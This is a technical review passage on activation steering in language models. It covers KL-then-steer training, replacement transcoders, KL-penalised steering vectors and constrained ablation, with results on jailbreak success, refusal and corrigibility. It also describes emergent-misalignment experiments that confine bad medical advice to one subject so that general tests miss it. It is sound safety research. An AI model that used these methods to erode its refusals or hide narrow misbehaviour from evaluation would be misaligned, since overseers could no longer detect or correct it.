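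Training with a vector of fixed sign can instead reduce how much of a trait the model learns. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, added examples of unwanted traits, such as overconfidence, to the training data of Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered the model towards a trait during preference training, the finished model showed much less of it than one trained without steering. The vector already supplied the trait, so training didn't have to change the weights to produce it.

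### Why the training doesn't cancel all steering

If training makes a model insensitive to steering vectors, it should also remove the effects that steering is meant to have. In the linear example, setting w·v to zero removes the shift on every prompt, including jailbreaks. Stickland and colleagues accept this objection in theory, but argue that jailbreak prompts are too unlike the general questions KTS trains on for the tolerance to extend to them.

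This is possible because a real network is non-linear and can respond to the same vector differently on different inputs. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from five models that had steering against refusal built into their weights and were then fine-tuned. Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the steering's effect on average, while the paper's reinforcement learning setup removed only 2%. The loss was larger when training pushed harder against the steered behaviour. KTS trains almost entirely on harmless requests, so it should put little direct pressure on how the model responds to attacks.

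But the tolerance has to spread from UltraChat to every other kind of harmless request without spreading to the requests that need steering, and no term in the loss controls where it stops. Steering might still have its full side effects on a harmless request unlike anything in UltraChat, such as a question about a long contract. It might also stop working on a harmful request phrased as an everyday question. Training on more varied prompts would reduce the first risk but increase the second.

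KTS therefore behaves somewhat like a gate that turns steering off for familiar prompts, but it has no adjustable threshold and its error rate is unknown. The published jailbreak results don't show where the boundary lies, because they combine plain and disguised requests into a single success rate.

### Results on Llama 2

Stickland and colleagues tested KTS with a vector that makes the model more cautious when applied at negative strengths. They built it from good and bad answers to harmful requests, so it was not one of the concept vectors used in training. The jailbreak test combined requests in several categories with ten attack templates. A second attack supplied the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. They again used MT-Bench to measure the quality of ordinary answers.

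| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Supplied openings that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

Steering still worked after the training. At a strength of −0.5, it lowered jailbreak success by 2.7 points in the KTS model and by 1.0 point in the original. That 1.7-point difference may be noise, because the benchmark held roughly 900 to 1,800 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points when comparing two models.

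KTS training prevented a larger share of the loss in answer quality at the weaker steering strength. Compared with the unsteered original, steering at −0.5 lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.48 points without KTS and 0.10 with it, so the loss was about four-fifths smaller. At −0.75, the loss was 1.86 points without KTS and 1.36 with it, or about a quarter smaller. The stronger setting also barely reduced jailbreak success any further in the KTS model, although it did help against supplied openings.

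KTS may have a further advantage that the equal attack success rates don't show. The judge model was instructed to count nonsensical answers as harmless, so a model badly damaged by steering can look safer than it is. Some of the original model's improvement at −0.75 may have come from nonsensical answers, and its lower MT-Bench score suggests it gave more of them than the KTS model did.

Stickland and colleagues tried four settings for KTS training, which gave unsteered scores between 6.44 and 6.63, and chose the best. The KTS model's unsteered score of 6.63 therefore doesn't show that the training improved the model. Leaving some batches unsteered helped when the vectors came only from concepts that had jailbroken the model in early tests, but made little difference with a wider range of concepts.

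### Prompts, preference fine-tuning and gates

Stickland and colleagues compared steering with other ways to make a model more cautious. They tried two system prompts, one warning that the next instruction seemed suspicious and one warning about the user. Their other main baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Training on 768 examples, half of them about harmful requests, took about 50 minutes.

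The table compares these methods with KTS, the probe gate and the Llama Guard 2 gate. The third column shows how much jailbreak success fell from the original model's 20.3%.

| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Relative fall | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTS, steered at −0.5 | 17.7% | 13% | 6.43 |
| Prompt: suspicious instruction | 11.6% | 43% | 3.54 |
| Prompt: suspicious user | 15.2% | 25% | 4.44 |
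| DPO (rank 128), unsteered | 14.3% | 30% | 6.43 |
| DPO (rank 128), steered | 13.4% | 34% | 6.17 |
| KTS with DPO (rank 128), steered | 13.5% | 33% | 6.30 |
| DPO (rank 1), steered | 7.7% | 62% | 6.01 |
| KTS with DPO (rank 1), steered | 10.6% | 48% | 6.10 |
| Original, steered at −0.5 with probe gate | 19.6% | 3% | 6.43 |
| Original, steered at −0.5 with Llama Guard 2 gate | 20.0% | 1% | 6.53 |
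| KTS, steered at −0.5 with Llama Guard 2 gate | 19.2% | 5% | 6.63 |

Both prompts made the model refuse too many harmless requests. This was a severe test of prompting, since every MT-Bench question came with a warning that the question or the user was suspicious. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of those questions, so adding the warning only to flagged questions would have kept the score at 6.53. In the newer comparison by Yang and colleagues, a well-written prompt compared well with steering, which also suggests that the result depends on the prompt and the task.

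Without any steering, the DPO model matched the KTS model's MT-Bench score of 6.43 and allowed fewer jailbreaks (14.3% compared with 17.7%). Adding steering to the DPO model helped little, perhaps because the steering vector came from the same safety data. Merging the DPO and KTS adapters gave nearly the same jailbreak rate as steering the DPO model alone, with an MT-Bench score 0.13 points higher. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it. The advantage of steering is that an engineer can change the vector or its strength for a single request.

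They also describe the original model with a Llama Guard 2 gate as comparable to the KTS model without one, though the two made different trade-offs. The gated model lost no quality but allowed only 0.3 points fewer jailbreaks than the unsteered model, while KTS allowed 2.6 points fewer and lost 0.10 points on MT-Bench. With the less accurate probe as its gate, the original model lost the same 0.10 points on MT-Bench and allowed 0.7 points fewer jailbreaks. KTS looks slightly better at equal quality, but the difference could again be due to chance.

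Gating and KTS also work together, because KTS reduces the damage when the gate applies steering to a harmless prompt. Steering at −0.5 lowers the KTS model's MT-Bench score by 0.20 points from its unsteered level. When the probe gates the steering, the drop is only 0.04.

### The 44% figure

Stickland and colleagues report in the abstracts of both their paper and its NeurIPS workshop version that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while keeping helpfulness close to the original model's. In the conclusion, they attribute the figure to steering a KTS model combined with DPO, but no published configuration matches it. A 44% reduction would leave 11.4% of jailbreaks successful. The combination left 13.5% successful with the rank-128 adapter, a reduction of one third, and 10.6% with the rank-1 adapter, a reduction of 48%.

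The introduction pairs the 44% drop in jailbreak success with a loss of only 1.5% on MT-Bench. But that loss matches the score of 6.43 for KTS steered at −0.5 without DPO, which reduced jailbreak success by 13%. KTS combined with DPO lost 3.5% on MT-Bench at rank 128 and 6.6% at rank 1. KTS alone therefore accounts for much less of the safety gain than the introduction implies.

### Does the tolerance carry over to other vectors?

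Stickland and colleagues steered the same KTS model against sycophancy to find out whether one training run can serve several purposes. They used multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, in which the user claimed to favour a randomly chosen answer. They built the vector from 40 separate examples.

| Strength | Original: chose user's answer | Original: correct | Original: MT-Bench | KTS: chose user's answer | KTS: correct | KTS: MT-Bench |
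|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 28% | 6.53 | 68% | 28% | 6.63 |
| −1 | 41% | 37% | 6.45 | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| −1.5 | 28% | 33% | 6.13 | 22% | 39% | 6.24 |

At each steering strength, the KTS model followed the user's suggestion less often than the original model did. It was also more accurate when steered. A system prompt against sycophancy lowered agreement with the user only to 56%. Combining that prompt with steering at −1.5 lowered agreement to 9% but reduced accuracy to 23%.

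The MT-Bench scores are weaker evidence that the tolerance itself carried over. Steering at −1.5 lowered the original model's score by 0.40 points and the KTS model's by 0.39. The KTS model scored higher under steering mainly because its unsteered score was already higher.

The experiment also complicates the explanation for why steering still works after the training, because the vector had a large effect even though these were harmless questions rather than jailbreaks. The multiple-choice format may have been unfamiliar enough for steering to keep working, or the training may have made the model tolerant mainly of vectors like those it was trained on. Steering the KTS model with one of its own training vectors, on both everyday questions and jailbreaks, would help distinguish these explanations.

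### Training a replacement layer

KTS was published in 2024 and tested on a model released in 2023, and no published work appears to have replicated it on a current model. Its closest successor is *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests its method on two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. KTS adapts weights throughout the model, while *STR* replaces the feed-forward step of one layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the step using a large dictionary of features. Steering changes only 256 of these features.

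They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector u. The loss has three parts:

L = target loss with steering + KL on protected prompts with steering + KL on all prompts without steering.

The KL terms compare the new model with the unsteered original. In the experiments, the target was corrigibility and the protected prompts were harmful requests, most of which the original model refuses. The target term addresses the main objection to KTS because the loss now explicitly rewards effective steering. After training, the researchers discard u, freeze the transcoder and build an ordinary steering vector for the new model.

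The table gives results for the difference-of-means vector on harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. The corrigibility score is the average probability of the corrigible answer.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: original, unsteered | 11.4% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| Attack success: original, steered | 45.9% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| Attack success: replacement, steered | 14.5% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
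| Corrigibility: original, unsteered | 77.1% | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| Corrigibility: original, steered | 80.3% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Corrigibility: replacement, unsteered | 78.5% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Corrigibility: replacement, steered | 79.5% | 82.2% | 84.1% |

The replacement removed most of a very large side effect in the Gemma models, and all of it in Llama. But the replacements were also more corrigible than the originals with steering off. Turning steering on raised corrigibility by about 3, 6 and 8 points in the original models, and by only 1, 3 and 6 points in the replacements. Part of the lower attack rate may therefore come from this weaker steering effect. In Llama, however, a supervised vector lowered corrigibility by 3 points in the original and raised it by 5 in the replacement.

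All the steered conditions used a strength of 2, so the experiments don't compare the models at equal target effect. They also measure side effects only on harmful requests, not false refusals or losses in mathematics or general knowledge. Unlike KTS, the method requires the developer to specify the target and the protected behaviour before training.

### What else training under steering can change

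Experiments with a different purpose suggest that models can learn to handle steered states. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. The trained models also gave the intended wrong answer more often, by 4 to 25 points on average across strengths, so the training did not make them resist steering.

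The training also had serious side effects. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even without steering. Half of the training data was ordinary instructions, but this evidently did not preserve these abilities. The KL penalty in KTS might protect them better, but a developer would need to test the trained model both with and without steering.

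Some models resist steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of its answers, while the steering continued. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track raised its rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but not more successfully. This resistance could also weaken steering meant to make a model safer, so results from Llama 2 7B may not carry over to larger models.

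A more radical option is to build control into the model from the start. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input that describes which features the next stretch of text should or shouldn't contain. Because the model learned to use these descriptions throughout pretraining, steering with them doesn't push it into unfamiliar states. The text can't alter the control input, so the steering is harder to override with a prompt. The model responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or activation steering, while staying fluent, and it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. But this approach requires pretraining a new model, whereas KTS adapts an existing one in half a day.

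## Can the steering vector itself be trained to leave other behaviour alone?

An engineer can train the steering vector itself and leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas KL-then-steer trains the model to tolerate the vector. Computing the vector as a difference of means does nothing to discourage side effects, but a training loss can penalise them directly. In experiments, such penalties removed most of the measured side effects and kept most of the target effect. They gave much less protection to behaviour that the training prompts didn't cover.

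The usual loss has two terms:

L(v) = L_target(v) + β E[ KL( p_v(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x) ) ].

The target loss is low when the steered model shows the target behaviour. The second term is the average KL divergence, over prompts x from a control set, between the steered model's predictions p_v and the unsteered model's predictions p₀. The coefficient β sets its weight. Training adjusts only the few thousand numbers in v, so the finished vector takes no more compute to use than any other. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a KL term of this kind in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* to keep a model's answers to harmless instructions the same when they removed a trained refusal direction.

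### Why the best vector avoids sensitive directions

For a small vector, both terms have a simple form. The target loss falls by about g·v, where g is the direction that lowers it fastest. The KL divergence is zero when v is zero and can never be negative, so it has no linear part, and its leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ vᵀHv.

The matrix H describes how strongly the model's predictions on the control set respond to a push in each direction. It is the same for both orders of the KL divergence. Minimising −g·v + ½β vᵀHv gives

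v = (1/β) H⁻¹g.

The best direction is therefore H⁻¹g instead of g. Suppose the two coordinates of the steering vector promote the target equally, so g = (1, 1), but the control prompts are nine times as sensitive to the second coordinate, so H is diagonal with entries 1 and 9. Then v = H⁻¹g = (1, 1/9) has a target effect of g·v = 1.11 and an off-target effect of ½(1 + 9/81) = 0.56. A vector along g with the same target effect is (5/9, 5/9), and its off-target effect is 1.54, almost three times as large.

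The best vector keeps a small component in the sensitive direction. Without that component, the vector would have to be (1.11, 0) to have the same target effect, and the penalty would be 0.62. A small push in a sensitive direction adds little to the penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the push. For the same reason, doubling the strength of any vector doubles its target effect but quadruples its penalty.

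In this approximation, β changes only the length of v, so a heavier penalty weakens the vector without making it more selective. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports an extreme case from a related kind of training, which builds a steering effect into a model and penalises movement away from the intended axis. At a penalty weight of 16, the trained model moved along that axis only 0.5% as far as it did without the penalty. The penalty had suppressed the whole edit, so the experiment couldn't show whether such a penalty can remove side effects while keeping the intended effect.

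### Calculating the cheapest direction

*FishBack* calculates the best direction from the model instead of finding it by training. For a single hidden state,

H = JᵀFJ.

The matrix J describes how a small change at the steered layer affects the final hidden state, and F describes how a change in the final hidden state affects the next-token probabilities. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the sensitivity at early and middle layers was concentrated, by one measure, in the equivalent of about eight of the 4,096 dimensions, or fewer than 0.2%. That estimate comes from an approximation that kept only 50 directions, but it suggests that a steering vector can avoid the sensitive directions and still have many others to use.

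The researchers tested *FishBack* by steering models to change a verb's form, for example from "run" to "runs". They steered with each method until the new form reached the same probability, then measured the KL divergence over all tokens unrelated to the change. At early and middle layers, the divergence with the difference-of-means vector was typically 2.2 times as high as with *FishBack* in Llama and 1.8 times as high in Qwen. To isolate the effect of H, they ran the same procedure with H replaced by the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally disruptive. The divergence was then typically 1.8 times as high as with *FishBack* in Llama and 2.5 times as high in Qwen.

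These figures are medians. Correcting with H gave the lower divergence in 70% of cases in Llama and 87% in Qwen, and the advantage was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested. The method needs a few hundred partial runs of the model for each prompt. The test covered only one predicted token, and its target was a verb ending, which is far simpler than honesty or caution.

At the final layer, an exact solution exists even for large changes. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from a linear probe for the target concept and look for the hidden state that reaches a chosen probe score with the smallest KL divergence. They prove that the solution is to add the probe's direction to the model's average output vector (the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by their probabilities), then find the hidden state that corresponds to the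 result. For a small step, this is the same as multiplying the probe's direction by H⁻¹.

In their example sentence, which begins "He is my", steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". The proof guarantees this only if the concept separates cleanly from everything else the model is predicting. In an example that steers Gemma 3 4B from "maintain" to "maintains", adding a probe for third-person verbs directly to the hidden state raised the probability of the unrelated word "to" along the way. The new method moved probability straight from one verb form to the other.

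### Constrained ablation

Even vectors built for harmless purposes can weaken refusal, so Li and Kasneci developed a way to repair a finished vector. Simply removing the part of the vector that lies along the best-known refusal direction restores little safety. Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions control refusal, and a given vector may disturb one of the others more.

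Constrained ablation learns which direction to remove. If v is the original vector and r is a direction of length 1, the repaired vector is

v* = [ v − (r·v) r ] × ‖v‖ / ‖v − (r·v) r‖.

The fraction restores the original length. Training changes only r, using three losses:

- The safety loss compares the steered and unsteered models on harmful requests and rises if steering makes words of refusal less probable.
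- The effect loss is the KL divergence between the model steered with v* and the model steered with v, on prompts that bring out the target behaviour.
- The false-refusal loss rises if steering makes words of refusal more probable on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The safety and false-refusal losses count only a short list of tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot":

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln[ p(s) / q(s) ],

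where the sum runs over the tokens s on the list. There are 17 of them for the Qwen models and 10 for Llama. Unlike a full KL divergence, this sum can be negative. Suppose the list held a single token that the unsteered model produces with a probability of 0.8 after a harmful request. If steering lowers this to 0.4, the safety loss is 0.8 ln 2 = 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the loss is −0.09. Training can therefore make the steered model refuse more than the original did. These two losses cover only the first four tokens of an answer, where most refusals begin, while the effect loss covers 16.

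Li and Kasneci treat safety as the goal and the other two losses as constraints with fixed tolerances. The training minimises

L_safety + λₑ (L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f (L_false − ε_f),

and after each step it adjusts both weights by the same rule:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (L − ε) ).

A constraint's weight rises when its loss is above the tolerance and falls when the loss is below it. For example, the effect constraint for Qwen2.5-7B started with a weight of 0.4, a tolerance of 0.003 and η = 0.25. If the effect loss were 0.043, the weight would rise to 0.41 at the next step. The tolerance for false refusals was zero. Adjusting the weights this way avoids a search for the right mix of losses, although Li and Kasneci still tuned the starting weights and η for each model.

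They trained on 1,844 harmful requests, plain or wrapped in one of three jailbreak templates, plus 1,000 harmless requests and 800 or 900 prompts for the target behaviour. Repairing one vector took about 90 minutes on a single GPU for the smaller models. The table gives attack success rates at a steering strength of 1, with the worst single result in brackets. The rates are averaged over vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and over seven conditions ranging from plain requests to automated attacks.

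| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repaired vectors made the Qwen models harder to attack than they were without steering. In Llama, they removed more than 90% of the damage.

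The repaired vectors also kept most of the target effect. GPT-4o scored the written answers for the target behaviour, and the repaired vectors' average shift from the unsteered score was 105% of the original vectors' shift in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. The loss in Qwen2.5-14B came mainly from positive steering, where about 75% of the effect remained. The tolerance εₑ controls the trade-off between safety and target effect. With the power-seeking vector in that model, a tolerance of 0.001 kept 93% of the effect and brought attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered level. A tolerance of 0.01 lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points and kept 40% of the effect.

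On ordinary instructions, the repaired vectors caused almost no more false refusals than the originals. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, they raised Llama's false refusal rate by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vectors. The original vectors had lowered that rate, so it ended close to the unsteered model's.

Li and Kasneci then dropped the constraints one at a time, using the corrigibility vector in Llama. The original vector had raised attack success by 18 points. The table shows changes from the unsteered model.

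| Constraints in training | Attack success | Corrigibility (0–10) | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
| Effect only | +0.2 points | +1.50 | +13.2 points |
| False refusals only | −0.7 points | −1.34 | +9.8 points |
| Neither | −0.7 points | −4.15 | +50.4 points |

Without constraints, training produced a vector that makes the model refuse most questions. This vector scored only 2.3 points higher on safety than the full method and raised false refusals by 50 points, but a developer who checked only attack success would have chosen it. It also reversed the target effect, because a model that refuses to answer scores low on corrigibility.

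The results show that a vector can keep nearly all of the target effect while doing much less damage to refusal. They are weaker evidence for Li and Kasneci's further claim that the damage comes from a single direction, because removing one freely chosen direction and restoring the length can make v point in any direction less than 90° from its original one. For example, removing (0, 1) turns (1, 1) into a vector along (1, 0). In effect, the method trains a new vector that must stay within 90° of the old one.

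The same geometry affects their comparison of how many directions to remove. Removing two directions from a power-seeking vector lowered attack success slightly more than removing one, but it cut the target effect by more than half. Whatever part of v is removed is itself a single vector, so removing two, four or eight directions cannot produce any vector that removing one could not. The differences must therefore come from how training proceeded.

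Each vector also needs a direction trained specifically for it. The directions learned for the three behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three from a sycophancy vector, steering raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Removing a direction trained for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

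### Confining an effect to one subject

A control set can also restrict a behaviour to one kind of question. The clearest test comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one field starts to give harmful answers in others. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally, to find out why the harmful behaviour usually spreads.

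Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model give bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When good advice on other subjects was added, the model still became generally misaligned even with bad advice making up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment fell to zero only when the data contained about twelve times as much good advice as bad, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

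A steering vector can be trained with a KL penalty to limit its effect on other behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4o took each medical example and wrote a closely matching one on another subject, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training made the bad medical answers more probable, while the KL penalty penalised any change in the model's predictions on the other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The method worked for low-rank adapters and for a single steering vector at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

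The result for the steering vector is surprising because the same vector is added to the hidden states for every question, whatever the subject. As with KL-then-steer, the method relies on later layers responding differently to the same vector on different prompts. Training can therefore separate wanted from unwanted effects more than a linear view of steering suggests.

The penalty needed a high weight. With a lower weight, the trained models also gave no misaligned answers at first, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. Training had still produced the general change, but it was too weak to show in the answers. With a higher weight, scaling up the parameters did not produce general misalignment.

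A small extension of the quadratic argument would explain why the weight matters here. If the target loss also curves, with a curvature matrix K, the best vector becomes

v = (K + βH)⁻¹ g,

and β now affects its direction. In the earlier example, let K be the identity matrix. At β = 0.1, the sensitive second entry is 58% as large as the first, so the vector still points roughly along g. At β = 10, it is only 12% as large. A weak penalty mostly shortens the vector, so the side effect returns when someone raises the strength. Testing a trained vector above its intended strength is a cheap way to check for this.

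The researchers took measurements to explain why training tends to produce the general change rather than the narrow one. The general change fitted the medical data better, even with smaller parameters, and random noise in the parameters harmed it less. When they continued training a narrow model without the penalty, it became generally misaligned again. The penalty therefore has to stay in place throughout the vector's training.

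In a reply below the post, one of the researchers suggests a reason. A narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and each failure adds a lot to the training loss. Suppose a general solution always gives the expected word a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.69. A narrow solution gives it 0.6 on 95% of questions but 0.001 on the 5% it doesn't recognise as medical. Its average loss is higher, at 0.83, even though it does better on most questions. A commenter objected that models identify medical questions easily and could treat doubtful ones as medical. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

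### Limiting the change on the steered prompt itself

A penalty can also work without a separate control set, by limiting how much steering changes the model's answer to the current prompt. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses such a penalty and adds a different vector at each position of the answer, to the last hidden state before the model computes its token probabilities. For every new prompt, the method generates a batch of answers, scores them with a reward model or a set of software tests, and adjusts the vectors to raise the score. It repeats these steps 16 or 32 times per prompt.

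The KL divergence over a whole answer is hard to use as the penalty. Changing an early token changes all the text that follows, and estimates of this indirect effect from a few sampled answers are very noisy. The researchers replace it with the quadratic approximation:

½ Σ u_tᵀ F_t u_t.

They estimate the matrices F_t from the first batch of unsteered answers and then keep them fixed. Each term is half the variance of the changes that steering makes to the token scores, with each token weighted by its original probability. Raising every score by the same amount adds no penalty, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

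For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If steering raises the less likely token's score by 0.1, the approximation gives 0.00045 nats, and the true KL divergence with the steered model first is 0.00047. If steering raises the score by 1, the approximation gives 0.045 and the true value is 0.073. The penalty can therefore substantially underestimate the effect of strong steering.

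The researchers compared several penalties on 100 prompts, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The divergence in the table is summed over answers of up to 512 tokens and measured on text from the unsteered model.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Direct estimate of the KL divergence | 8.49 | 120.1 |
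| Penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Quadratic penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |

The quadratic penalty gave the highest reward and cut the divergence by 71% compared with steering without a penalty. It beat the direct estimate on both measures, perhaps because the direct estimate is so noisy, though the researchers did not establish the cause. The length penalty can't be compared fairly because it kept the vectors so close to zero that they had little effect. In a wider test, the quadratic penalty had the highest mean reward in five of seven model-task combinations and tied for the highest in a sixth.

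This penalty limits the total amount of steering without distinguishing wanted changes in the answer from unwanted ones, so the method relies on the reward to favour the wanted ones. On the preference task, the same reward model both guided the steering and scored the result, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's errors. The method also has to generate 256 to 1,024 answers for each prompt, and it produces no reusable vector.

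A much cheaper option is to keep an ordinary vector and use the KL divergence only to limit its strength. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, did this with a vector that shortens a model's written reasoning. They prove that, for one predicted token and a vector of length 1, the KL divergence with the unsteered model first is at most

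¼a²γ² + ¼Laγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴,

where γ is the steering strength, a measures how strongly the vector changes the token scores, and L limits how quickly that sensitivity can change as the push grows. From this they derive the largest strength that keeps the divergence within a budget ε. If L is close to zero, the limit is simply

γ_max = 2√ε / a.

With their budget of 0.001 nats and a = 0.2, the strength could be at most 0.32. A divergence this small can't change any token's probability by more than about 2.2 percentage points. If the first token of a refusal had a probability of 0.9, it would therefore keep a probability of at least about 0.88, whereas a limit on average perplexity would allow it to fall sharply.

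In practice, the limit is only an estimate. Azizi and colleagues set a to the median over 50 hidden states, so the vector has a stronger effect than the median on about half of them. At a state where a is twice the median, the bound can reach four times the budget. They also use the 95th percentile for L instead of the maximum. The budget applies to each token separately, so divergence can add up over an answer. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, unsteered answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged 3,984 tokens. At that length, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token could total about 4 nats.

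Steering cut the average length of those answers by 61%, to 1,543 tokens, so small changes at each token can evidently alter a whole answer a great deal. Accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 88.8% without steering. In the same model, the calculated strength was close to the point at which accuracy began to fall. But the 50 calibration examples were the same kind of mathematics problems as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether limiting the strength this way would preserve the model's refusals or conversational ability.

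### What the control set leaves out

A penalty can protect only the behaviour that its training prompts elicit. Constrained ablation has a loss for refusal but none for mathematics. In Llama, the original vectors lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 to 6.8 points at a strength of 1. The repaired vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points, even though the repair removed nearly all of the damage to refusal. The effect loss may even help to preserve the damage to mathematics, because it trains the repaired vector to match the original.

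Training can also make an unprotected behaviour worse. In the earlier example, training moved most of the push into the first direction because the control prompts barely responded to it. Suppose that another group of prompts, missing from the control set, has the opposite sensitivities, 9 and 1. On those prompts, the off-target effect is 1.54 for the vector along g and 4.51 for the trained vector (1, 1/9). The training objective favours directions that barely affect the control prompts, including any that affect only the missing prompts.

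The control prompts do not have to match later prompts exactly. Li and Kasneci tested three automated attacks not used in training. With one of them, at a steering strength of 1.5, the original vectors raised attack success in Qwen2.5-14B by 47.7 points, while the repaired vectors raised it by 1.4 points. The new attacks presumably disturb much the same refusal mechanism as the training templates. Mathematics depends on other computations, which harmful requests use little.

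Protection can weaken at strengths beyond those used in training. Li and Kasneci trained Llama's vectors at strengths of 0.5 and −0.5. Averaged over the three behaviours, the repaired vectors raised no attack's success rate by more than 5 points, even at a strength of 1.5. But for corrigibility alone, one attack template succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering. The original vector had raised that template's success rate by 47.2 points, so the repair still removed most of the increase.

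The control set should not include every available prompt, because some would overlap with the target. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case in ordinary fine-tuning by computing the KL penalty on the same examples that taught the narrow behaviour. This prevented general misalignment, but it also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour and hindered a harmless arithmetic task that required unusual answers. The medical experiment avoided this conflict by taking its control examples only from other subjects.

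Rare prompts need a separate loss, even if the control set includes them. If harmful requests make up 1% of the set, and steering causes a divergence of 1 nat on those and none elsewhere, the average is only 0.01 nats. A single averaged penalty would barely increase, even though the change is large enough to remove many refusals. Constrained ablation avoids this by giving harmful and harmless requests separate losses. A developer could do the same for mathematics, long documents or other languages, but each added loss requires more data and further constrains how the vector can produce the target effect.

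To measure how far the protection extends, a developer could leave one kind of prompt out of the control set, train the vector, and compare its divergence on the omitted prompts with that of an untrained vector that has the same effect on the target behaviour. Fomin applied the same principle when testing probes on left-out datasets. Li and Kasneci's tests with new attacks are a partial version, since they varied the attack but not the behaviour to be protected.
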